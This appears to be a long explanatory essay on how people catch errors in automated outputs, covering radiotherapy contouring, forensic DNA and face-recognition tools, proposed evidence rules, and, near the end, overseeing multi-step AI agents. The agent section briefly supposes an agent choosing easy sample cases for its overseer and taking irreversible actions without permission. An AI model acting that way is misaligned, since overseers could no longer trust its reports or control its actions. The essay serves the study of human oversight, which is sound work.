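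Two attempts to help the physicists made no difference. In half of the plans, each target's name included "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin", but the physicists seem to have paid little attention to this. The researchers then added an outline 5 mm outside the original target to the first ten plans and asked for another review. This didn't reduce the false alarms, though one physicist who had ignored margins earlier began to flag them after the subject had come up.

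The physicists did better with prescriptions and never flagged a correct one, but the paper's catch rate of 80% is doubtful. Four of the five found the wrong prescription in the first ten plans and three found the one in the second ten, for a total of 7 out of 10, or 70%. The text mentions two wrong prescriptions in the second set, but the list of plans contains only one. If there were two, and three physicists found both while the other two found one each, the total would be 12 out of 15, or 80%.

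The errors were hard to see in the finished plans, because the plans met their dose goals for the targets that the software had been given. In the plans with wrong margins, at least 98% of the prostate target, including its margin, typically received 59.0 gray (the unit of radiation dose) or more, above the required 57. When Court and colleagues recalculated this dose for the correct target, it was 56.2. For the lymph nodes, it fell from 44.9 to 41.8, against a requirement of 44.65. Every later step was consistent with the wrong margin, so a reviewer who checked the dose against the displayed target would have found a good plan.

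### Checking the number before it becomes a shape

Court and colleagues' participants suggested six remedies and ranked them by expected effectiveness. They put default margins set by each hospital first, followed by an alert whenever someone changes a default, checklists, automated verification, training and, last, warnings in the user guide. The group based this ranking on discussion and didn't test it.

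A margin is easier to check when someone enters it on the form, because the reviewer only has to compare "3 mm" with "6 mm", not measure a shape. Nealon and colleagues' hazard test offers limited support for checking at this stage. Trainee oncologists compared a form with the patient's prescription and caught 6 of 8 planted errors. After the researchers reorganised the form, a new group caught all 10. The improvement could be chance (p = 0.18 by Fisher's exact test), and the errors concerned doses and lymph nodes, not margins. Still, both catch rates are encouraging for such a quick comparison.

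Checklists have also had some success. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, gave eight physicists automatically generated plans with planted errors. The physicists found 27 of 40 errors without a checklist and 35 of 40 with one, but they always used the checklist second, when they had more practice. In a randomised test of a revised checklist, trainees found 21 of 40 errors without it and 21 of 30 with it, which was not a statistically significant improvement. No trainee without the checklist caught a target that didn't match the prescription, and only 17% of those with it did. The published results don't include a false alarm rate.

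A longer checklist also means more work. The American guidance, AAPM's *Strategies for Effective Physics Plan and Chart Review in Radiation Therapy* (2020), contains 135 items for physicists to check, according to *Development and evaluation of an automated report-based chart checking tool*. Software is well suited to many of these checks. An abstract in *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), from Europe's radiotherapy society, ESTRO, describes a script that found errors in 33% of 1,228 plans. Staff corrected the errors before approval. At Cleveland Clinic, the number of potentially serious errors fell from 14 in 2014, when the clinic introduced automatic checks, to 3 in 2015, according to its paper *Automated screening reduces errors in radiation treatment planning*. Neither source counts the errors that the software missed, so we can't tell what share it caught. Other changes could also have contributed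 to the clinic's improvement.

Automated verification works best when there is a definite value to compare with. A program given the hospital's protocol can easily detect that someone has entered 3 mm instead of 6 mm, but it can't use the protocol to check whether the original target outline is in the right place.

One proposal is to show physicians where the model is unsure of an outline. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI-based auto-segmentation*, had four oncologists correct AI outlines for 35 patients, first without and later with a coloured map of the model's uncertainty. With the map, they edited 50% fewer points where the model was most certain, and three of them worked 14% to 33% faster. The AI's outlines were very close to the oncologists' final ones, so many of the edits they skipped may have been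 unnecessary. But the researchers planted no errors, so they couldn't measure how often the map made the oncologists miss one.

The map can also direct attention to the wrong place. *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* shows one example with high uncertainty throughout a target that the model had drawn partly wrong, and another with high uncertainty for a rectum that it had drawn well. A false alarm like the second takes some of the physician's time. An error where the map shows low uncertainty is more dangerous, because Rogowski and colleagues' oncologists edited such areas less.

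## What do forensic tools show about scores, match lists and intermediate results?

A physician can check a doubtful contour against the scan underneath. Forensic examiners often receive outputs that are harder to check, such as a number for the strength of DNA evidence, a ranked list of fingerprints, or a label saying that two photographs show the same person. Some of their tools also show the steps behind the result. Examiners seldom learn for certain who left a trace, so casework may not teach them which outputs were wrong.

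### From peaks to a likelihood ratio

A forensic DNA test typically looks at about 20 places in a person's DNA, called loci, where the number of times a short sequence repeats varies between people. Everyone has two versions, or alleles, at each locus, and analysts name each allele by its number of repeats. The instrument draws a peak for each allele it detects, and more DNA usually gives a higher peak. *Developments in forensic DNA analysis*, a 2021 review, explains that mixtures from several people are hard to read because there are more peaks, some alleles may be missing, stray ones may appear, and one person's two peaks may differ in height.

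Suppose two people contributed to a sample and one locus has these peaks (all the numbers in this example are invented):

| Allele | 12 | 14 | 15 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak height | 900 | 1,000 | 280 | 320 |

The two high peaks probably come from one person and the two low ones from the other. The person with the low peaks would then have contributed (280 + 320)/2,500, or 24%, of the DNA. One person could instead have 12 and 15 and the other 14 and 17, but each person's two peaks would then be very unequal.

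*First impressions matter*, a 2025 study of forensic statistics, describes how earlier methods could be biased if analysts settled on one reading of a DNA mixture before estimating how rare it was. Newer programs, called probabilistic genotyping software, weight many possible combinations by how well each explains the peaks. For example, a program might give a weight of 0.90 to the combination in which the smaller contributor has alleles 15 and 17, which the suspect also has.

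The program's final output is a likelihood ratio, which here compares the suspect with an unknown person as the smaller contributor. If each of the four alleles makes up 10% of those in the population, 2 × 0.10 × 0.10, or 2%, of people have 15 and 17. All the combinations in this example are then equally common, so the calculation reduces to

likelihood ratio = weight of the suspect's alleles / share of people who have them = 0.90 / 0.02 = 45

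The peaks are 45 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. The program multiplies the ratios from all the loci, so three loci like this one would give a combined ratio of about 91,000.

An analyst can check some of the steps. They can add up the peak heights to confirm the 24%, and would catch the error if the program had reported 45%. They can also see whether the combination with the most weight pairs peaks of similar height. But no one can tell from the peaks whether that combination's weight should be 0.90 or 0.80, and nothing visible in the sample corresponds to the final ratio.

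The analyst also makes decisions that affect the result, such as how many people the software should assume contributed DNA. Outside information can influence these decisions. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites an experiment in which DNA analysts interpreted the same mixture differently if they knew that one of the suspects had accepted a plea bargain.

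### Two programs and one sample

In a California drug case, two probabilistic genotyping programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, analysed the same DNA evidence. Both favoured the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed to it, but they differed greatly on how strongly the evidence supported that hypothesis. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, reports a likelihood ratio of 24 from STRmix and between 1.2 million and 16.7 million from TrueAllele, depending on the reference population.

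So the programs agreed on which way the evidence pointed but differed by a factor of at least 50,000 on how strongly. For someone who initially thought the defendant was as likely as not to have contributed, a ratio of 24 would leave a 4% probability that he had, while a ratio of 1.2 million would leave a probability of less than one in a million.

Small differences at each locus can produce a gap of this size. With 20 loci, an average difference of a factor of 1.7 per locus would be enough, because 1.7²⁰ is about 41,000. An analyst who compared the programs one locus at a time might see nothing alarming.

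Thompson compared the programs' results locus by locus. He traced the gap to differences in their models, their thresholds for counting a peak and their estimated mixture proportions, and to a special procedure that TrueAllele used at some loci. The intermediate results helped explain the disagreement, but they didn't show which program was closer to the truth, because nobody knew for certain whose DNA was in the sample.

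The programs' supporters attribute most of the gap to differences in the input data. In *TrueAllele® Featured On Dateline Episode in Bucket Hat Case*, Cybergenetics, the company behind TrueAllele, says that its program can use all the peak data, while STRmix applies a height threshold. The company also says that STRmix gave more exclusionary results when it received more of the peaks. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023) defend STRmix in *Comments arising from WJ Thompson*, but they also report that more similar inputs produce more similar outputs.

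A second suspect, with alleles 13 and 17 at the invented locus, shows how this could happen. If a program uses every peak, the smaller contributor seems to have 15 and 17, which is strong evidence against this suspect. A program with a threshold of 300 discards the peak at 15, which has a height of 280. That leaves only a 17 from the smaller contributor, so the calculation has to include the possibility that the other allele was a 13 that the test failed to detect. Both programs could process their inputs correctly and still report very different ratios.

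The right threshold is in dispute. Lowering it keeps more real peaks but also lets in more noise. Perlin, Dormer and colleagues (2014) argue in *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* that thresholds discard a lot of identifying information, but Perlin founded the company that sells TrueAllele, the alternative to thresholds.

An analyst with only one of these programs would have had no disagreement to investigate. Explaining the disagreement also required a specialist with access to both sets of results, and Cybergenetics says it answered more than 120 of his points. Few defence lawyers could pay for such an exchange.

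We can't tell from one case how often programs disagree this much. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, reports that STRmix and a third program, EuroForMix, generally gave ratios for mixtures within a factor of ten of each other. Their results for single-person samples matched to four significant figures.

Thompson concludes that these programs rest on a "lattice of contestable assumptions". He recommends validating them on samples that come from known people and closely resemble the evidence in real cases. Developers and laboratories have done many validation studies. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* lists several for STRmix, including tests of how well it separates people who contributed to a mixture from people who didn't. These studies measure the program's errors, but researchers don't seem to have tested how often analysts notice a wrong weight or mixture proportion.

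### When the true fingerprint is far down the list

Fingerprint examiners use software to search a large database for prints similar to one from a crime scene. The software lists the results with the most similar first. This ranking works as a recommendation about where to look, and the examiner decides whether any of the prints match, using the prints themselves as evidence.

In an experiment published in 2012, Dror and colleagues varied the position of the known true match in these lists. They gave 23 examiners 3,680 lists as part of their normal casework, an average of 160 each, with about 15 prints per list.

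The true match's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. When examiners identified the wrong print, it was more likely to be near the top, even if the right one was further down. They also spent more time on the print listed first, according to Stewart and Kukucka.

In ordinary casework, examiners have good reason to spend more time on the first print, because good software usually puts the true match near the top. The habit becomes harmful when the software ranks the match too low, which is when the examiner most needs to correct the software. The lists in the experiment contained more such cases than an ordinary search would, so the experiment shows that rank influences examiners but doesn't measure how many mistakes this causes in practice.

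Some examiners have proposed hiding the similarity scores and shuffling the list. This would remove the misleading cue, but also a useful one for deciding which prints need the most attention. An examiner with 15 prints in random order would have to give them all the same attention, and might be tired by the time they reached the true match.

Examiners comparing prints already miss true matches more often than they make false ones. In a palm-print test described in the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions*, 226 examiners wrongly matched 0.7% of the prints that came from different people and wrongly excluded 9.5% of those that came from the same person. A design that only prevented false identifications would not address the more common error.

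### "Same person" or "different people"

Face-recognition software can reduce its output to one of two labels. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested how such labels affect people's judgments. They analysed results from 343 paid volunteers, who were not trained face examiners. Each volunteer compared 12 difficult pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person.

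Some volunteers saw no labels. The others saw "same person" or "different people" next to each pair. The researchers had assigned these labels themselves but told the volunteers that each label came from either a computer or a human. About half of these volunteers saw each pair with one label and the rest saw it with the other, so the labels were wrong half the time.

| Label | Said "same" when the faces matched | Said "same" when they didn't |
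|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

Volunteers rejected 75% of the wrong "same person" labels and 66% of the wrong "different people" labels. These look like fairly good catch rates, but people who saw no labels did better on the same pairs, judging 81% and 70% correctly. Volunteers also rejected 28% of the correct "same person" labels and 17% of the correct "different people" labels. They were making up their own minds about most of the faces, with a modest push from the label. (Howard and colleagues counted "not sure" as "different", which affects these percentages.)

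Labels could have this effect by distracting people from the faces or by changing how much similarity they require before saying "same". To separate these explanations, Howard and colleagues measured how well people told matching pairs from non-matching ones:

d′ = z(share of matching pairs called "same") − z(share of non-matching pairs called "same")

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and a higher d′ means people were better at telling the faces apart. d′ was 1.39 without a label, 1.24 with "same person" and 1.38 with "different people", and the confidence intervals overlapped. The labels therefore had no clear effect on this ability, but "same person" made people accept a weaker resemblance as a match. If that is right, clearer photographs might raise accuracy without removing the label's influence.

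It made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a human, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than a computer's (8%). Stated trust predicted behaviour poorly, as it did for the clinicians who said they distrusted printed ECG diagnoses.

Howard and colleagues were following up an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, in which the labels were right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports that wrong labels lowered people's accuracy even when the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found the effect again in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, and it was stronger when masks hid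 part of the face. People seem to rely on the label more when the evidence is harder to read, which is also when the software is more likely to need correcting.

### Errors that most people could see

In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), participants often failed to correct a simulated face-recognition system's errors, even though it erred only on pairs that over 89% of people judged correctly without help. Similarity between the faces is therefore unlikely to be the only reason people miss such errors. Participants also overruled many of the system's correct decisions. Across the experiments, the system improved people's accuracy, but people using it did worse than the system would have done alone.

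A lack of ability or evidence does not easily explain this result, because participants could see the faces and nearly all could judge them unaided. They had both a low catch rate and a high false alarm rate, so telling them to be more sceptical might improve the first but worsen the second.

Hua and colleagues asked 129 people to judge each pair before seeing the system's decision, then let them change their answer. They told participants, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. The researchers created its six errors in 78 pairs by reversing its decision on pairs that a real face-recognition program had scored close to the borderline.

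The system's advice improved people's overall accuracy, especially when they had seen the faces for only two seconds, but their accuracy fell on the pairs that the system got wrong. Some people must therefore have switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, so deciding before they saw the advice didn't fully protect them from the system's errors.

However, the faces disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, before participants gave their first answer. They couldn't look again when the system disagreed with them. The experiment therefore tested how people combine advice with their memory of the evidence. That may be realistic for a busy border crossing, but not for an examiner who has weeks to study two photographs.

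### Replacing the label with a score

Face-recognition programs calculate a similarity score and display "match" if it exceeds a cut-off. The label alone doesn't show how close the score was to the cut-off, but designers could easily show the score as well. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) compared 54 people who saw such a score with 56 who saw only "match" or "mismatch". Each person judged 160 pairs of faces, first without the software's output and then with it. Only 16 pairs showed different people, to reflect how few travellers carry someone else's passport.

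People who saw scores and people who saw only labels were equally good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. But those who saw only labels answered "match" more readily, so they were more likely to miss the rare impostor. Their confidence also rose by about the same amount whether the software's score was near the cut-off or far from it. People who saw scores changed their confidence less when the score was near the cut-off. For matching pairs, the correlation between the score and the change in confidence was 0.68 for people who saw scores and −0.11 for people who saw only labels.

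Showing the score therefore helped people decide how much to rely on the software for a given pair. They couldn't check the score itself, just as a cardiologist can't check a confidence figure against the scan. People's similarity ratings correlated only moderately with the software's, at 0.54 for matching pairs and 0.43 for non-matching pairs.

There are two reasons for caution about the benefit. First, the researchers ran the groups as separate, consecutive experiments, so the participants may have differed from the start. The extra tendency to answer "match" was already present in the judgments people made before seeing the software's output for each pair. Mueller and colleagues think people learned it from the long run of "match" labels, which is plausible but not certain. Second, the software made no errors on these faces, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people catch its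 errors. Accepting every output would have given a score of 100%, but no participant scored that high.

A score can also change what people think they see. Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 people a real surveillance image of a criminal suspect and three candidates whom face-recognition software had supposedly found. All three were innocent lookalikes. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84.

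| Random score | Average similarity rating, from 1 to 7 | Share of the identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

People thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the suspect, but they were no more likely to identify that candidate. So a study that measured only similarity ratings would have overstated the effect of the score on decisions. All three scores may also have been high enough to make each candidate seem plausible.

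More worryingly, 110 of the 149 participants (74%) identified someone, when the right answer was "none of them". There was no group without scores, so it isn't clear how much the software's supposed confidence contributed to these errors. People may assume that a list of candidates must include the right one, whatever the scores.

### Showing which parts match

Other forensic tools mark the places where two items agree. When a pistol fires, the rear of the cartridge case presses against a metal surface called the breech face, which leaves fine marks on it. Examiners compare these marks to decide whether the same gun fired two cartridges. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed a method that divides a three-dimensional scan of one cartridge case into small squares, called cells, and searches for each cell in a scan of the other.

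A cell counts as matching only if it passes three tests:

1. The surface in the cell must closely resemble a patch on the other cartridge case.
2. The software must have to rotate the cell by about the same angle as the other matching cells.
3. It must also have to shift the cell by about the same distance in the same direction.

Suppose 14 of 20 cells each resemble a patch on the other surface, and all 14 line up with their patches after a rotation of about 3 degrees and nearly the same shift. The 14 cells then fit the other surface as a single piece. If they needed 14 different rotations, the resemblances would probably be coincidences. NIST initially proposed six matching cells as the minimum for declaring a match.

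An early NIST test used 40 cartridge cases fired with ten consecutively made pistol slides. The number of matching cells perfectly separated the 63 pairs from the same slide from the 717 pairs from different slides. This is good evidence that the method works on this type of gun, but 40 cartridge cases are too few to establish how often it makes errors.

The cells give an examiner more to check than a score alone. The examiner can open the two scans and see whether a marked cell contains real scratches, or whether all the matching cells are crowded into one damaged corner. But an examiner can't tell from the cells alone whether other guns have the same marks. A worn cutting tool can leave similar patterns on several breech faces in a row, so every cell could truly match even if the cartridge cases came from two different guns.

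Researchers don't seem to have tested whether examiners catch more false matches when they see the positions of the cells than when they see only how many match.

Marked features could even make some errors more persuasive. In 2004, the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings after a database search returned his print as a candidate. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* attributes the error partly to confirmation bias and the unusual similarity of the prints. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that, after examiners had seen Mayfield's print, they began to find features in the Madrid print that were not there.

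Mayfield's print resembled the one from Madrid in many places. If software had highlighted those places, an examiner might have checked each one carefully and found nothing wrong. To catch the error, the examiner would have needed to look at the places that didn't match, or to record the features of the Madrid print before seeing Mayfield's. Examiners are less likely to look at the differences if the software marks only the similarities.

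### The layers between a disk and a date

Examiners nearly always view digital evidence through software, because nobody can read the magnetic or electrical states of a disk directly. In *Defining Digital Forensic Examination and Analysis Tools Using Abstraction Layers* (2003), Brian Carrier described this software as a series of translation layers. Each layer takes an input, applies a set of rules and produces an output, which becomes the input to the next layer. Carrier argued that an examiner must have access to each layer's inputs and outputs to verify a result by hand or with another tool.

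For example, suppose a photograph on a camera's memory card seems to place a suspect at a crime scene at 14:30. Many cards use the FAT file system, which stores the time of a file's last change in 16 binary digits:

| Stored digits | 01110 | 011110 | 00101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 14 | 30 | 5 |
| Meaning | Hour | Minute | Seconds, divided by two |

The stored time is 14:30:10. An examiner can confirm this translation by hand, and any correct program will give the same answer. But FAT doesn't record the time zone. If the camera's clock was set to Paris summer time, which is two hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and the software labels the result "14:30 UTC", the photograph will appear to have been taken two hours later than it was.

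If the examiner can see each layer, they can find that the digits and the decoding are right but the time zone is an unsupported assumption. Even a second program may not reveal this to an examiner who has only "14:30 UTC", because it could make the same assumption. No layer shows whether the camera's clock was correct, so the examiner has to get that evidence elsewhere.

Carrier distinguished errors caused by faulty software from errors inherent in the rules it follows. Reading minutes as hours is a software bug. But a rule for guessing which scattered pieces of a disk once formed a deleted file can fail even when it is programmed correctly, so Carrier wanted tools to account for that uncertainty.

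An examiner can repeat the translation of a date because it follows exact rules. A neural network that labels photographs also has layers, but seeing the millions of numbers that pass between them wouldn't help anyone verify that a photograph contains a gun. A tool could technically meet Carrier's requirement for this kind of output, but doing so would be useless in practice.

Bollé, Casey and Jacquet argued in *The role of evaluations in reaching decisions using automated systems supporting forensic analysis* (2020) that practitioners should evaluate an automated classification before basing a decision on it. That includes asking how well the system performs, whether people can understand what its output means, and how strongly the output supports one explanation over another.

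Suppose software searches 50,000 photographs on a phone for guns, and 20 of them contain one. It flags 90% of the photographs with guns and 1% of the others. (These numbers are also invented.) The software then flags 18 photographs with guns and about 500 without, so only 3.5% of its flags are correct, even though a photograph with a gun is 90 times more likely to be flagged than one without.

Here a person can easily check each flagged photograph by opening it and looking. The two guns that the software missed are a bigger problem, since nobody is likely to look for them among more than 49,000 unflagged photographs. A flag is more dangerous when the photograph is too blurred for a person to judge, because the examiner can then rely only on the software's error rates, which may have been measured on much clearer photographs.

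### Shadows and "fake" scores

Examiners have a similar choice of evidence when they suspect that someone has altered an image or made it with AI. A detector may return a score, such as "97% fake", or software can help them measure something in the picture that has to obey the laws of optics.

Shadows are a good example. If a scene has one small light source, a straight line from any point on a shadow through the point on the object that cast it leads to the light. In a photograph, all such lines must therefore pass through one point, which may lie outside the picture. (If the light is behind the camera, the lines have to run the other way to reach that point.)

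Suppose an examiner draws these lines for three posts and a person, using horizontal and vertical positions in the image:

| Object | Tip of shadow | Top of object | Height of line at horizontal position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First post | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 12 |
| Second post | (6, 0) | (6, 3) | Passes through 12 |
| Third post | (12, 0) | (11, 2) | 12 |
| Person | (10, 0) | (11, 2) | −8 |

The three posts' lines meet at (6, 12), but the person's line passes far from that point. Either the person doesn't belong in the scene or the measurement is wrong. Another examiner can check this by redrawing the lines with a ruler.

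Farid and Bravo found in 2010 that people often failed to notice impossible shadows, reflections and perspective in images. The measurement is useful because people only have to judge whether some lines meet at a point, which they can do well.

Perspective provides a similar check. Lines that are parallel in the real world, such as the edges of a straight road, must meet at one point in a photograph unless they are also parallel to the camera's sensor. If the lines of lettering on a wall meet at a different point from the lines of the bricks around it, someone may have added the lettering later.

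These checks can still go wrong. An examiner may match the tip of a shadow to the wrong part of an object, the ground may slope where the shadow ends, or there may be a second lamp. Lens distortion can bend the lines. Most importantly, although the method can expose some fakes, correct shadows don't prove that an image is real, because a careful forger or a good image generator can get them right.

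A "fake" score covers more kinds of manipulation and takes less work, but its meaning depends on the images used to test the detector. Suppose the detector gives a score of at least 97% to 600 of 1,000 fake images and 6 of 1,000 real ones. A score that high is then 100 times as likely for a fake image as for a real one. If a messaging app has compressed the images, perhaps 300 fakes and 30 real images will reach 97%, and the same score is only 10 times as likely for a fake.

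An examiner can learn which ratio applies only from tests on similar images. Examiners would probably do best to use the detector to choose images for closer study and to report any measured inconsistencies separately. As with matching cells, no experiments seem to compare how often examiners catch errors in the two kinds of output.

### How far should examiners rely on an algorithm?

In *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* (2021), Swofford and Champod proposed a six-level scale of how much forensic examiners rely on algorithms, from not at all (level 0) to completely (level 5). Up to level 2, the conclusion rests mainly on the examiner's own judgment, and any algorithm serves as a check after the examiner has formed an opinion. From level 3 upwards, the conclusion rests mainly on the algorithm, and the examiner has less influence.

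The scale describes who has the most influence, not whether anyone can check the output. A laboratory could use either a bare similarity score or a map of matching cells at level 2. Either way, the examiner would compare the cartridge cases first and then look into any disagreement, but the map would show them where to look.

If the algorithm comes second, examiners still do all the work themselves, as in other designs that make people decide first. The results from Hua and colleagues also suggest that some people will abandon a correct first opinion. A laboratory could guard against this by requiring examiners to record their first opinion and justify any later change with evidence. At the higher levels, the examiner mostly checks the algorithm's conclusion, a task that people did badly in the face-matching experiments.

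### The stalled US rule on machine evidence

Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's testimony must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The same test covers software that the expert uses. But the rule doesn't clearly apply if a party presents the software's output without an expert, for example through a witness who ran a face-recognition system but doesn't know how it works.

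Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. The judiciary's rule-makers published a version for comment in August 2025, which UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces. It applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, but exempted "the output of basic scientific instruments". This exemption only partly matches the distinction between measurements and judgments. A thermometer reading would presumably be exempt, but a DNA program's estimate of mixture proportions probably would not, even though it is an intermediate result.

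The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in May 2026 not to move the proposal forward. It reports that most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad and that commenters disagreed about whether courts should always require an expert. The committee's new draft covers only artificial intelligence, ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and requires notice to the other side. The committee chose to consult specialists before deciding whether to publish this draft.

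Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. According to the advocacy group LCJ, the committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider, among other things, whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

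Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, has proposed a different solution. In an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Courts generally don't let witnesses repeat what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, then use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. The committee had considered the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, which isn't possible with software.

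The committee's draft wouldn't require a system to display intermediate results, though they could help a party meet the draft's standards. Under the accompanying note, courts should consider whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the other side has enough information about how and why the process works. If nobody can explain the process, the court should usually find that the party hasn't shown it to be reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and present validation studies that show a low error rate.

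Validation shows how often a system is wrong on the test samples, which may be enough for a judge deciding whether to admit its output. A defendant who believes the output is wrong in their case needs something more specific, such as a peak below the threshold or a mistaken time zone. In the California drug case, even if both programs had excellent average error rates, the court couldn't have used those rates to decide whether to believe 24 or 1.2 million.

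## Can the work of a general AI agent be broken into parts that people can check?

Heart scans, treatment plans and DNA profiles each come with a familiar set of quantities, so designers can decide in advance which ones to show. A general agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out open-ended tasks over many steps, has no such set. It might compare museum pass prices for one user and rewrite billing software for the next, so someone, often the agent itself, has to choose what to check each time.

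Agents also take many steps, most of which are no use to an overseer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs in which agents worked on websites. The average run had about 12 steps, but an overseer would need only three of them to verify the answer. The rest were page loads, abandoned searches and failed clicks. These were short tasks, and agents now take on work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

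Small error rates add up over that much work. If an agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time, independently, and never corrects itself, it completes 200 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Agents can correct themselves, but often don't. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the failure happened, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. So in roughly 63% of all failed runs, the log already contained a clue that no agent acted on but a careful overseer could have used.

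Finally, agents take actions, and they may have deleted records, sent emails or spent money by the time anyone looks at their work. By contrast, when a program draws a bad outline of a patient's heart, a doctor can correct it before it affects the patient's treatment.

### Cleaning a customer database

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicates from a database of 12,000 customer records and recommend which accounts to close. (The numbers are invented.) The agent could reply "close these 40 accounts", and a manager who doubted the list would have to redo much of the work. Or it could report the steps in a form that the manager can check:

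| Output | What the agent reports | What the manager can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Row counts | 12,000 before, 11,400 after, 600 duplicates merged | Counts in the backup and the new database |
| Rule applied | Close an account with no orders for 24 months and no money owed | Company policy |
| Sampled records | 20 of the 600 merged pairs | The original records |
| Reversible changes | Accounts marked "to close" but still open, backup kept | A trial restoration of the backup |

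Each of these catches a different kind of mistake. If the agent had accidentally deleted 1,000 records, the new database would have 10,400 rows and the counts wouldn't add up. If it had used 12 months instead of 24, the manager would see that in the rule. Wrong merges are harder to find because they leave the counts unchanged. If 30 of the 600 merges combined two different customers, a random sample of 20 would include at least one wrong merge about 65% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 96% of the time. The manager would still have to recognise it as wrong. The manager should also draw the sample personally, in case the agent picks easy cases.

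Suppose the company moved its phone orders to a separate system three years ago, and six of the 40 customers order only by phone. The row counts still add up, the rule matches company policy, and the sampled records match the originals, because the original database doesn't contain those orders either. The company can reopen the accounts after the customers complain, but the manager couldn't have spotted the mistake beforehand from the agent's report. The pilots who chose Hanover had the same problem, because every value in their table could be right even though the table left out the traffic.

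Reversing the agent's work also has limits. If each merge of two records automatically emails the customer, restoring the backup brings back the records but doesn't recall the 600 emails.

### From factored cognition to step-by-step supervision

Researchers tried to divide hard judgments into checkable parts well before today's agents. Factored cognition is the idea that people can answer a hard question by splitting it into sub-questions, each small enough to answer without knowing much about the rest, and combining the answers. In 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed a way to train AI based on this idea. A person answers a question with help from copies of a model, which handle the parts, and the model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself. In 2021, Wu and colleagues applied a similar idea to books. Their model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries,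 so people could judge each piece of its work without reading the whole book.

Related research asked whether to reward a model for its final answer or for each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that rewarding only final answers produced about as many correct answers as rewarding each step, but more of those answers rested on faulty reasoning. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in solutions to harder problems and used them to train a second model to score solutions and choose the best of many attempts. This model chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

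In both projects, people checked steps so that a model could learn from their judgments. This may leave users with fewer errors to find, but it doesn't show that they can find the remaining ones. The mathematics experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closer to testing that, because students had to find the faulty step in a finished solution. Drawing the steps as a diagram made students more accurate and faster, at 57.9 seconds per problem compared with 64.7 for ordinary text. But the solutions had only four to seven steps, and students didn't have to decide which ones were worth reading.

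For agents, software now does much of the step-checking during training. The agent in *Fara-1.5* (2026) is trained only on practice runs that pass three automatic checks, one of which rejects any run where the agent took an irreversible action without the user's permission. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a checker that separately scores how the agent worked and whether it achieved the goal. The checker also looks for unrequested side effects and gives more weight to screenshots than to the agent's own claims. Checkers that looked only at the final screen, or at a few fixed points, did worse on long runs, and a manager who looks only at the final list of 40 accounts has the same disadvantage.

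### An AI that divided up the questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested a form of factored cognition. They compared two kinds of help on 122 questions that the model, GPT-5-mini, was unusually unsure about. The questions came from eight datasets covering factual searches, long stories, science, logic and deception by AI assistants.

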